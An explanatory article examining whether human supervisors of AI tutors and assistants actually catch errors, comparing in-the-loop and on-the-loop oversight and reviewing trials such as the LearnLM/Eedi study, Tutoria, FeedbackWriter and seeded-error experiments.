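# Does a Human in the Loop Actually Supervise AI Tutors and Assistants?

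## What does it mean for a person to supervise an AI tutor or assistant?

An AI tutor is a program that converses with a student about schoolwork, today usually using a large language model. An AI assistant converses about anything and may also act for its user, for instance by visiting websites or running code. Both make mistakes, and some of their users are children. Companies, schools and lawmakers often respond to these concerns by pointing to a person who supervises the system, and the European Union's AI Act requires such supervision for uses it classes as high-risk. Researchers call this human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of its use. This definition covers very different arrangements.

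### One message, three arrangements

A human in the loop is a person who must approve each AI output or action before it takes effect. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British schools, run by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, in which a human tutor read every message the AI tutor drafted before it was sent. One draft misquoted a student as saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 is 2, and asked how the student got that. The human tutor changed the 2 to a 3 before the student saw the message. The correction implies that the student had given the right answer, 3.

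In another classroom, the chatbot answers the same student directly while the teacher has a live dashboard. SchoolAI, a company that supplies chatbots to schools, offers a dashboard called Mission Control. *How SchoolAI protects students with real-time safety monitoring* (Roberts, 2025) describes how a teacher can read every chat as it happens and pause one that looks worrying. The teacher is a human on the loop, meaning that the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The false 2 reaches the student at once. The teacher will correct it only if she happens to be reading that chat, because the automatic alerts respond to things like sadness or bullying, not arithmetic mistakes.

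At home the student puts the question to ChatGPT, on an account linked to a parent's. According to OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, linking gives parents no access to conversations and no real-time monitoring. Automated systems look for prompts that suggest serious self-harm concerns or violence, a small team of trained reviewers examines what the systems find, and the parent may then get a notification. The parent would get no notification about the 2. This is after-the-fact review, in which a person reads logs, summaries or alerts once the AI has already acted.

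Robinson's *What makes an AI platform safe for K-12?*, another SchoolAI article, gives an example of a more serious message. One morning, a usually cheerful student of Hanna Kemble-Mick, a Kansas school counselor, put her head on the table and would not talk. A few minutes later the girl typed to the chatbot that her parents were divorcing, and Kemble-Mick read it on the dashboard. Supervision worked there as its advocates hope. But the counselor had already noticed that something was wrong, and the company chose the story, so it doesn't show how many such messages teachers miss. On the home account, news of a divorce alone would meet neither of OpenAI's grounds for a notification.

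Robinson calls this live monitoring "a human in the loop at all times", which shows how loosely people use the phrase. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* defines it almost as broadly, to include any AI system whose operation involves human feedback or intervention. Military writers tend to be stricter. In *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, a pilot in the loop authorises each stage of an engagement, while a person on the loop monitors and can override. The strict usage is worth keeping because it separates systems by what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If a teacher is in the loop, a draft isn't sent until they have read it, but if they are on the loop, the reply goes out whether they read it or not. When a teacher on the loop doesn't intervene, an observer can't tell whether they were satisfied with the reply or distracted.

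Reviewing a reply after it is sent can't stop a student from reading a wrong number, but it can sometimes still prevent harm. A teenager who has written about suicide may still be hours or days from acting, so a quick alert could matter a great deal. Reviewers can also look for patterns over weeks and have the developer change the system, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

### Supervisory control

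Engineers were studying this kind of work decades before chatbots. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used the term supervisory control for instructing an automated system, monitoring it, and stepping in when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a workshop where nine experts discussed it with power plants and aircraft in mind. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary form. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. Under the strict definition, the computer responds to new information largely on its own, with only a blanket authorisation from a person, as a chatbot does when it answers a student directly.

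Sheridan and Hennessy give the supervisor five tasks, here with a teacher's version of each:

1. Planning: deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. The teacher wants hints on fractions, without answers.
2. Instructing: putting the plan into the computer. The teacher writes the prompt or chooses the settings.
3. Monitoring: watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments. The teacher reads chats.
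4. Intervening: breaking in to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency. The teacher pauses a chat and walks over to the student.
5. Learning: drawing on experience to plan better. The teacher rewrites the prompt for next week.

In a later essay, *Automation*, Sheridan added a sixth task, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosing deserves its own place because a teacher who sees that a student is confused still has to work out whether the AI tutor caused the confusion.

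In consumer products, one person seldom does all these tasks. Some fall to the provider, which develops the AI system, and others to the deployer, such as a school or tutoring company, which puts it to use. In the British trial, Google was the provider and Eedi the deployer. When a family uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is both. The trial's tutors monitored the model and intervened, but they did not write its standing instructions. Parents can set quiet hours or switch off voice and image features, which is a modest kind of instructing, but they cannot monitor.

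Sheridan and Hennessy did not expect a supervisor to see everything, because a complex, partly autonomous system produces more events than one person can follow. Even a person with all the facts may be unable to weigh them. They wanted designers to show only the information a decision requires, in the most understandable form, with alerts for trouble and suggestions for what to do. This is sensible, and today's dashboards follow it closely. But it also leaves part of the supervision to the software, since a teacher who opens only flagged chats depends on the software to flag the right ones.

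They also argued that how much an operator checks depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which can differ from how trustworthy it is. An operator with too little trust wastes time on needless checks. Too much trust is more worrying with AI tutors, and Sheridan listed misplaced trust and the abandonment of responsibility among the ways automation can harm people.

### Four conditions

What must be true of a supervisor for supervision to reduce risk at all? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four requirements: causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (which includes the ability to stay attentive), and fitting intentions. They hold that a supervisor is effective if and only if all four are present. Applied to a single bad reply, their account comes down to a chain of conditions:

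1. The person can see the relevant output.
2. The person notices that it is wrong.
3. The person has time and authority to act.
4. The person acts in a way that prevents the harm.

The parent of a ChatGPT user sees almost none of the conversations, and so can't catch errors in them. Someone who does see the output may still not notice an error, because they don't know enough or aren't paying enough attention. Psychologists distinguish several ways attention fails. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than the task requires because it has been reliable. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. The vigilance decrement means that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they monitor. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind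 will wander. They consider this a failure in the job's design, since no ordinary person could do it as designed.

They say an observer without authority can only watch the risk come about, and they call a stop button that does not work a "pseudo-option". Timing matters as much in a chat, because a pause button is of little use once the student has read the reply. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control in badly designed oversight, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

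The last condition is easy to overlook. A human tutor can replace one wrong hint with another, and a parent can respond to an alert about self-harm by punishing the child. The supervisor's motives matter too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad or conflicting intentions, but suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

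Supervision works only if all four conditions hold, so modest weaknesses compound. If each condition holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones held, all four hold in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of cases, or about 66%. About a third of bad replies would then cause harm even with a fairly good supervisor.

### Who supervises, and what they want

Hired tutors have the clearest assignment as supervisors. Those in the British trial were qualified teachers who took responsibility for every message sent. When asked for LearnLM's most useful feature, 82% chose supporting several students at the same time, which also lowers a tutoring company's cost per session. But this gain depends on tutors spending less time on each message, which leaves them less time to read it carefully.

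A teacher with a dashboard can't watch it all the time, because they also have a class to run. Roberts acknowledges that teachers are often away from their desks while students use SchoolAI, which is why alerts about self-harm and sexual content also go out by email. Teachers who prepare material with a chatbot are in the loop in the strict sense, but the work takes a lot of their time. EdSurge's *Why a Teacher in the Loop Isn't Optional in the Classroom*, from December 2026, describes seven mathematics teachers who used ChatGPT to personalise word problems and kept having to fix the results. Candace Walkington, who led the study, said the effort had not shrunk in three years, even with training.

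Of the people who supervise an AI tutor or assistant, parents probably care the most but see the least. Their supervision also depends on the teenager's consent, because a teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, although OpenAI then notifies the parent.

Company reviewers are specialists who don't have a class to teach. Third Space Learning, a tutoring company, records every session with its AI tutor Skye. Software sorts possible concerns into five levels of severity, and a safeguarding team reviews the flagged sessions, the most serious in near real time. These reviewers rely on the software to choose which sessions they review, they don't know the child, and they work for the company that makes the product. They also have to worry about false alarms. Alert precision is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. A company can raise it by sending alerts only in the clearest cases,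 but it will then miss more of the less obvious problems.

With a general assistant, the supervisor is often just the user. Gaube and colleagues treat user and overseer as roles that one person can fill. Combining them is awkward because people delegate a task to save effort, and checking each step uses up the effort saved. At work, productivity targets may further discourage checking by rewarding quick acceptance of whatever the AI produces.

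### Why counting interventions is not enough

Evidence about supervision usually comes as one of three rates, and mixing them up causes much confusion. The error rate is the share of AI outputs that are wrong or harmful before any person checks them. The intervention rate is the share of outputs that the supervisor edits, replaces or stops. The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that the supervisor notices and corrects.

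Take two invented tutors who each review 1,000 drafts, of which 20 contain an error.

| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts changed | 250 | 30 |
| Errors corrected | 4 | 18 |
| Intervention rate | 25% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 20% | 90% |
| Errors that reach students | 16 | 2 |

Tutor A looks like the more diligent supervisor but lets through eight times as many errors as Tutor B. Most of A's changes concern tone or emojis. If the tutors add no errors of their own, the share of messages that reach students with an error is the error rate multiplied by one minus the catch rate, regardless of the intervention rate. That share is 1.6% for A and 0.2% for B.

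Companies can calculate the intervention rate from their logs. The catch rate is harder to measure because it depends on how many errors nobody noticed. To measure it, someone must either independently re-examine the approved messages or place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the AI's outputs and check whether the supervisor catches them.

### Two versions of the claim

The claim that supervision protects users has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, supervision makes the product safe. Roberts comes close to this claim, writing that SchoolAI's alerts appear at the top of the teacher's dashboard, "ensuring that no critical message goes unseen". Taken literally, this means that the software flags every critical message and a teacher reads every flag. Even then, the teacher would still have to respond appropriately. SchoolAI's *Transparent, teacher-controlled AI* claims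 that this happens too, describing alerts as "ensuring appropriate adult intervention".

Supervision in the weak form lowers some risks. When OpenAI announced its alerts in *Introducing parental controls*, it wrote, "No system is perfect." Its help page describes the alerts as one way to keep families informed, with no guarantee that they will catch every emergency.

The strong and weak claims require different evidence. Showing that serious errors regularly get past supervisors is enough to disprove the strong claim. Testing the weak claim requires comparing similar users with and without the supervisor. It could still be false for a given product, because overseers sometimes introduce errors and biases themselves, as Gaube and colleagues note. Such evidence is scarcest where people are least involved. NSSA's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a Stanford guide to kinds of tutoring, finds that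 questions about student safety remain open as direct human relationships play a smaller role.

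## How often do tutors and teachers change what the AI wrote?

In two studies where a teacher had to approve every AI draft, teachers changed 26% and 22% of the drafts. Few of the changes corrected mistakes. More often the teacher let a student move on, shortened a comment or deleted an emoji. An intervention rate is harder to define for two other systems, which leave more of the work to the person.

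### Approving every draft

The British trial of LearnLM ran from 13 May to 30 June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. The platform, Eedi, teaches mathematics in short units of multiple-choice questions, in which each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered 91 of them a pre-written hint and the other 74 a chat. For each chat, the platform randomly selected whether one of 17 expert tutors would write the messages or supervise LearnLM. The chat looked the same to students in both cases.

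LearnLM drafted replies using the question, the student's answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. It was instructed to guide the student with short Socratic questions without giving the answer away. The tutor then approved the draft, edited it or wrote a new one, and was supposed to send only what they would be satisfied to send as their own. Of 3,617 drafts, tutors sent 2,691 (74.4%) unchanged and changed 926 (25.6%). A typical chat had about eight turns, so tutors changed about two messages per chat on average.

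Published approval rates for this trial differ. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* gives a headline figure of 76.4%, which counts edits of one or two characters as approvals. An Eedi news page gives 82.3% for what appears to be the same measure and doesn't explain the difference. One-character edits made up 5.5% of all edits and two-character edits 2.4%, which together is about 73 drafts, or 2% of the total. Adding that 2% to the 74.4% of drafts approved unchanged gives 76.4%. Adding 5.5 and 2.4 directly to 74.4 gives exactly 82.3, so someone may have mistaken shares of the edits for shares of all drafts. If so, 76.4% is correct. Eedi has since used the 74.4% figure in *Launched*, its April 2026 announcement of a second trial.

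*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate for a different kind of work, commenting on students' short written answers in subjects such as chemistry and computer science. On the platform studied, Tutoria, the teacher first tags an answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect. A language model then drafts the feedback, and the teacher accepts, edits or rewrites it. The 117 teachers in the data accepted 1,050 of 1,349 drafts (77.8%) without changes. Because they had already judged whether each answer was correct, the model had less opportunity to get that wrong.

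### What the edits were for

In the LearnLM trial, 44.3% of edits concerned pacing, 33.6% factual or contextual clarity, and 19.5% tone or persona. A Google model proposed a category for each edit afterwards, based on the messages, and researchers and two expert tutors checked the results. Tutors were not asked for their reasons at the time. All five tutors interviewed brought up pacing, which supports the finding that it was the most common reason for edits.

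One student had found the right answer, and LearnLM drafted a message with a question about why it was right. The tutor edited the draft for pacing, replacing the question with the explanation. One tutor imitated how students reacted to such questions: "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?"

Most edits in the clarity category did not correct mistakes. In one example, LearnLM's draft asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in the context of a graph, and the tutor instead asked how many students were in the class. About 310 edits fell into this category, while the safety audit found only five drafts with factual errors and none with harmful content. The reviewers looked at drafts that tutors had changed, so we can learn little from this about errors the tutors missed.

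Some of the tutors' edits reversed what LearnLM had been instructed to do. An example prompt published with the trial asks for "a creative variety of emojis", and tutors kept deleting emojis. The same prompt lets LearnLM either end the chat when a student already knows the answer or keep questioning the student in case they were guessing. Tutors often thought the questioning went on too long. Rewriting a few lines of the prompt might have prevented many of these edits, which tutors had to make one message at a time. The intervention rate therefore partly reflects how much the tutors agreed with the prompt.

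The median edit altered 59 characters, which the paper describes as just a few words, but that can be a lot in a short chat message. In a conversation about the probability of snow, LearnLM's draft asked the student to confirm what they were saying about the chances of snow and no snow. With a 59-character edit, the tutor instead asked what the two chances must add up to, which is a more useful question. Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, an article based on an interview with the company's chief impact officer, Bibi Groot, describes roughly half of the edits as small tweaks, such as replacing "nearly" with "not quite". The larger edits tended to come at the end of a conversation, when the tutor could see that the student was ready to go back to the lesson.

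Teachers who edited Tutoria's feedback mostly shortened it. Edited drafts went from an average of 48 words to 41, close to the 42-word average of the drafts teachers left alone. Teachers also cut explanation, and the share of edited drafts that were mainly detailed explanations or strategies fell from 60% to 48%. A few edits overturned the model's assessment. One teacher replaced congratulations with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Another added a warning about plagiarism, which the model had no obvious way of detecting.

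Borchers and colleagues also tried to predict from the text of a draft whether a teacher would change it. Their best model scored 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the text matters, but much of the decision must depend on the student, the situation and the teacher.

### Some teachers never edit

Teachers using Tutoria varied widely around the average. Of the 117 teachers, 57 never changed a draft. Half changed fewer than 6% of theirs, the top quarter more than a third, and the top tenth about two thirds. On these figures, a student's chance of getting feedback that a person has revised depends heavily on which teacher the student has.

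But most of these teachers reviewed only a handful of drafts, while a few reviewed a great many (the mean was 11.5 per teacher, with a standard deviation of 39.6). If every teacher had the same 22% chance of changing each draft, a teacher with three drafts would have a 47% chance of changing none of them, and a teacher with 20 drafts would have less than a 1% chance. So some of the 57 may not have seen a draft they disliked. Chance is a much less likely explanation for teachers who reviewed many drafts and changed none, but Borchers and colleagues don't say how many of those there were.

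The data also combine controlled studies with ordinary classroom use, and the platform switched language models during data collection. Teachers who know they are in a study may read more carefully than teachers with a lot of marking to finish. The 77.8% figure averages both situations, so it isn't a good estimate for either.

Borchers and colleagues warn that teachers who accept a draft don't necessarily agree with it, since they may lack time or find editing a nuisance. They doubt that teachers can realistically monitor everything an AI system does in a classroom. They argue that if most drafts go out unchanged, the model's default behaviour matters a great deal, and evaluations that assume teachers will fix its flaws understate the harm. This seems right to me even on a generous reading of the editing figures.

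### Starting from an empty box

With LearnLM and Tutoria, a teacher who writes nothing can still send a complete message. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested FeedbackWriter, a system that works the opposite way. In an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan, 11 teaching assistants commented on essays by 354 students. The assistants used FeedbackWriter for one of the two assignments and a version without AI for the other.

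For each item in the marking rubric, FeedbackWriter highlights the relevant sentences of the essay, marks the item as met or missing, and offers two comments, one from a language model and one that instructors supplied from earlier semesters. The comment box stays empty until the assistant inserts one of these comments or writes their own. Lu and colleagues chose this default to discourage overreliance on the AI.

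The assistants produced 6,121 comments on 703 essays. They inserted an AI suggestion 3,141 times (51% of comments) and an older comment 1,348 times (22%). They then edited 806 of these inserted comments, about 18%. They asked for a new AI suggestion only 230 times, because they found it easier to fix the wording by hand.

It is harder to tell how often the assistants dismissed a suggestion. The system evaluated 24,853 rubric items and had an AI comment for each, and the assistants used about one in eight of these comments. They didn't necessarily reject the rest, since an assistant has little reason to comment on something the student already did well. The met-or-missing judgements are more informative because the assistants used them to assign scores. They reversed 11.3% of these judgements.

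Assistants reversed 4.7 of the AI's judgements per essay on first drafts of the first assignment, and 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues credit clearer rubrics, which made the AI's judgements more accurate. But the groups had swapped by then, so different assistants were using the AI, and their habits may explain part of the drop. The assistants probably also left some wrong judgements in place. An expert who rescored 60 essays disagreed with the same AI method on about 15% of items, somewhat more than the assistants' 11.3%.

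The assistants edited comments mainly to make them more useful. They added hints about where to revise, merged several comments into one, and cut explanations that busy students would skip. They also edited comments on answers that nearly met the rubric. For example, when a student called almond milk and oat milk "substitutes" but the rubric required "substitutes in consumption", an assistant added the question "What kind of substitutes are they?" In interviews, the assistants said they made their own judgement before checking the AI's, but the logs don't show whether they did.

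Tutor CoPilot gives the human a still larger role. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested the system with 783 tutors from FEV Tutor, an online tutoring company, who taught mathematics by chat to students in a southern US school district. The tutor runs the conversation and can press a button to see three possible replies, which they can use, edit, regenerate or ignore. *Research Notes*, from the education research initiative Stanford SCALE, contrasts this with LearnLM's single draft. Choosing among three replies may encourage closer reading than approving one, but neither trial tested this.

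A tutor who ignores all three suggestions is tutoring as usual, so an intervention rate would mean little here. How often tutors ask for help would be more useful, and the trial's results allow a rough estimate. Giving tutors access to the tool raised the share of sessions in which students passed a short closing test by 4 percentage points, while using it raised the share by an estimated 14. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an estimate of how often tutors with access used the tool, roughly three sessions out of ten.

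| System | Who supervised | What they approved | Intervention rate | What edits were for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM | 17 expert tutors | Every chat message | 25.6% of drafts | Pacing, clarity, tone |
| Tutoria | 117 teachers | Feedback on short answers | 22.2% of drafts | Mostly shortening and simplifying |
| FeedbackWriter | 11 teaching assistants | Essay comments and rubric judgements | 11.3% of judgements reversed; about 18% of inserted comments edited | Adding hints, explaining near misses, merging, shortening |
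| Tutor CoPilot | Tutors at an online company | Suggestions they had asked for | Not reported | Simplifying language for the student's grade |

The rates are hard to compare across systems. Reversing a yes-or-no judgement is different from rewording a chat message, and the assistants in Michigan filtered out the AI comments they didn't want before editing any.

### What students gained

The LearnLM trial measured three outcomes. The table gives the estimated success rates, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. Given the data and the statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies within its interval.

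| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on retrying the same question | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Correct on any later attempt in the unit | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

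Chats with human tutors and with supervised LearnLM were both clearly better than hints at helping students fix a mistake, and differed little from each other. On the next unit, students tutored by supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those with human tutors (interval −1.4 to +12.4), with an estimated 93.6% probability of a real advantage. This is encouraging, but it doesn't fully support the headline on Eedi's news page that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support. Eedi later called the findings "signposts, not conclusions", which is a fairer description of a seven-week trial that tested transfer on the same day.

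Groot's tentative explanation, as Eedi reports it, is that the human tutors diagnosed a misconception and fixed it quickly, while LearnLM made students work through their own reasoning. The tutors' most common edit cut that questioning short. If Groot is right, they may sometimes have done this too early, though perhaps they stopped the questions only when they were just annoying students. The trial can't show which, because no students received LearnLM's drafts unedited. Three of the five tutors interviewed described learning from LearnLM's approach. If they used it when tutoring alone, the trial would understate the difference between the two kinds of chat.

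FeedbackWriter improved students' revisions. Scores rose by 23 percentage points from first to final draft with AI suggestions and by 17 without. After adjustment, final drafts scored about 5 points higher with the suggestions, which is half a standard deviation, or roughly two more rubric items met. However, Lu and colleagues scored the drafts with the same AI method that produced the suggestions. The assistants also wrote far more comments when they had the AI (on the second assignment, about 15 per first draft, compared with 7.5 without it), so students may have improved just because the comments covered more of the rubric. The groups did not differ significantly on a later test of economic knowledge, and the AI did not save the assistants time.

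With Tutor CoPilot, the share of sessions in which students passed the closing test rose from 62% to 66%, and from 56% to 65% for students of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with access asked students to explain their thinking more often and gave generic praise less often. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on participation or on students' ratings of their tutors. It makes sense that advice helped the weakest tutors most, but they may also be the least able to recognise a bad suggestion, and the main results don't show how often they accepted one.

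### Newer trials

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial in April 2026, with 1,525 students in 10 British schools. Eedi describes four groups. One gets pre-recorded videos and practice questions, and another gets human tutors. The other two get an AI tutor, and a human reviews every message before it reaches the student. In one of these two groups, the AI also receives information about the student's past work, which could reduce some kinds of edit. In the first trial, LearnLM had no record of earlier chats, so it could not greet returning students the way one tutor liked to.

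The new trial fixes some weaknesses of the first. Each student stays in one group throughout, and the main outcome is an independent standardised test. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), the trial's public registration, lists outcomes for learning, students' attitudes and tutors' experience. It lists neither an intervention rate nor a catch rate, though the platform could record interventions. Tutors still rotate among the groups from day to day, so they may again carry habits from one group to another. Eedi expected results by September 2026 but does not appear to have published them by early December.

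J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a larger trial of Eedi's platform planned for the 2026–27 school year, with about 236 classes and 5,900 students. The trial's primary outcome is mathematics achievement. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 causal studies of AI in education in November, up from 20 in March, with the fastest growth in studies of AI that students use directly.

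Eedi intends to move from checking every message to having a human on the loop, who gets an alert when a conversation goes off track. In the LearnLM trial, tutors checked the AI's drafts before students saw them, but Stanford SCALE takes the results to suggest that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own". If the drafts had gone straight to students, an average chat would have included about two messages that a tutor wanted to change.

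## When supervisors approve nearly everything, are they checking?

Suppose a company reports that its tutors approve 99% of an AI tutor's messages without changes. The AI may make a mistake in one of every 100 messages, and the tutors catch it. Or it may make mistakes in ten of every 100, and the tutors catch only one. The approval rate is the same, but in the second case nine of every 100 messages reach students with a mistake.

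### The arithmetic of approval

The number of errors that supervisors find depends on three quantities:

errors found = drafts × error rate × catch rate

The number of drafts and the number of errors found aren't enough to work out how often the system makes errors or what share of them the supervisor catches. A careless supervisor of a bad system can find as many errors as a careful supervisor of a good one.

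The intervention rate is harder still to interpret, because supervisors also change drafts that contain no error:

intervention rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × share of error-free drafts changed

In the LearnLM trial, the safety audit found factual errors in only five of the 926 drafts that tutors changed, so nearly all the known interventions belong to the second part. The other changes show that tutors were reading the messages, but a tutor can notice an unwanted emoji without checking the arithmetic next to it.

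Five errors in 3,617 drafts is 0.14%. That is LearnLM's true error rate only if nobody missed any. Other combinations would also have produced five found errors:

| Assumed error rate | Errors in 3,617 drafts | Catch rate that gives five found errors | Errors reaching students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 5 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 18 | 28% | 13 |
| 1% | 36 | 14% | 31 |
| 3% | 109 | 5% | 104 |

These rows are illustrations, not estimates. To choose between them, we would need to know how many errors were in the 2,691 drafts that tutors sent unchanged.

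### What the LearnLM audit covered

The trial paper, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, describes the audit in two ways. Its results section first describes an audit of "the full corpus of 3,617 messages". A few lines later, it describes a narrower review, in which the supervising tutors checked "the corpus of edits and re-writes" after the trial and found the five errors. The methods section supports the narrower description. The researchers counted the drafts that tutors had approved unchanged, but sorted only the changed drafts into categories, then searched "the coded corpus" for harmful or false content. So "full corpus" seems to mean that every draft was included in the count of approvals and edits. The paper doesn't describe anyone rereading the approved drafts for mistakes.

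The paper's headline figure gives the five errors as 0.1% of all drafts. This treats every approved draft as correct, but we don't know that they were. The five errors are 0.5% of the 926 drafts that reviewers searched, but that isn't the error rate either, because tutors had picked out those drafts as needing a change.

The audit shows that LearnLM made at least five factual errors and that tutors corrected those five before students saw them. But if a tutor approved a draft with a wrong number in it, the reviewers never saw that draft.

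The reviewers' findings hint that tutors missed fewer errors than the more pessimistic rows of the table assume. Suppose tutors missed 31 errors, as in the third row. They changed about a quarter of all drafts, so they would probably have changed some of these 31 for an unrelated reason, such as an emoji, and left the error in. At the usual rate there would be about eight such drafts, but the reviewers reported none.

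It doesn't rule them out, though. Someone who edits a message probably reads it more closely than someone who approves it unchanged, so nearly all the missed errors could be in unedited drafts. The reviewers were also comparing each draft with its edited version to work out why the tutor had changed it. That task draws attention to the changed words, so the reviewers could have overlooked errors that the tutor had also missed.

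Three of the five errors were easy to overlook. In each, LearnLM told a student they had given an answer they hadn't: 2 instead of 3, "Certain" instead of "Impossible", and 0.3 instead of 0.5. These messages made sense on their own, so a tutor could catch the error only by checking what the student chose. Another error, a stray word in Chinese characters, was easy to spot.

A study of a similar task found a much higher error rate, partly because it defined errors more broadly. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that a language model gave to 70 students on a statistics mock exam. Like LearnLM, the model had the correct answers to work from, but 167 pieces (7%) still contained errors, defined as anything that might confuse, distract or mislead a student. LearnLM's tutors changed 8.6% of all drafts for factual or contextual clarity, so the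 two systems might not differ much by a similarly broad standard.

### How long the tutors looked

The trial paper also has some indirect evidence about how carefully tutors read. After the trial, Google and Eedi ran an informal simulation in which six tutors handled as many chats as they could while six others played the students. Tutors working alone handled an average of 2.3 chats at once, and each chat took 3.9 minutes. Tutors supervising LearnLM handled 3.5 at once, and each took 5.1 minutes.

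Dividing the length of a chat by the number of simultaneous chats gives the tutor's own time per chat, which was about 102 seconds when the tutor wrote every message and 87 seconds when LearnLM drafted them. Simply clicking "approve" would have saved far more than 15 seconds, so these tutors must have done more than that. But they may have spent much of the time rewriting messages or following longer conversations rather than checking facts.

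At about eight drafts per chat, 87 seconds leaves 11 seconds per draft, including time to read the student's reply and make any edits. That is enough to read a one-line message and compare it with a multiple-choice answer, but not to work through a difficult problem independently. The simulation was small, and its tutors were working at the limit of their capacity, so tutors in the real trial may often have had longer.

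### Planted errors

Seeded errors give a direct measure of the catch rate. The closest match to a tutor approving AI drafts comes from medicine. Biro and Ratwani, in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, describe an experiment that they and their colleagues published in 2025. They asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to messages from fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained a planted error:

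- a typing error, in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on Covid vaccination
- a reply that understated the urgency of a possible blood clot
- a reply that overlooked signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in a child

The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor caught all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only five of the 20 noticed the ketoacidosis, which the AI had treated as a stomach bug.

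Between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error and at most nine sent the draft unedited, so for each error at least four doctors edited the draft but left the error in. A company's logs would record each of these edits as an intervention.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Their opinion of the drafts was therefore a poor guide to how many errors they had let through.

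The experiment was small, and no real patient's health was at stake, so the doctors may have read less carefully than they would at work. To catch two of the errors, they also had to notice a danger that the draft understated or left out, which is harder than checking a highest common factor. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, so the doctors had more reason to stay alert than tutors who almost never find one.

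### Programmers who did check

Another experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), shows in more detail where checking fails. Each of 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, did six short programming tasks using a coding agent, an AI assistant that writes and edits programs by itself. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the supplied automatic tests fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that the code was wrong but passed the tests. Participants' code had to pass these tests before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

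Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect (4.30 on average) than when they hadn't (4.12).

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants made some effort to check the work beyond running the required tests, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the example in the instructions or testing a cancelled charge would not.

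Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to review its own code | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
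| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Tutors can miss errors even when a company says that they read every message. They can check tone and grammar by reading the draft alone, but to find out that LearnLM has misquoted a student, they have to compare the draft with the student's answer, and nothing in the draft prompts them to do so.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference is presumably repair time, so five more minutes wouldn't necessarily have helped participants find the defects they missed. Participants who caught one silent defect and missed another also rated their checking as more thorough on the one they caught, by 0.93 points on a five-point scale. They seem to have had some idea of how hard they had looked, even though their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they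 had succeeded.

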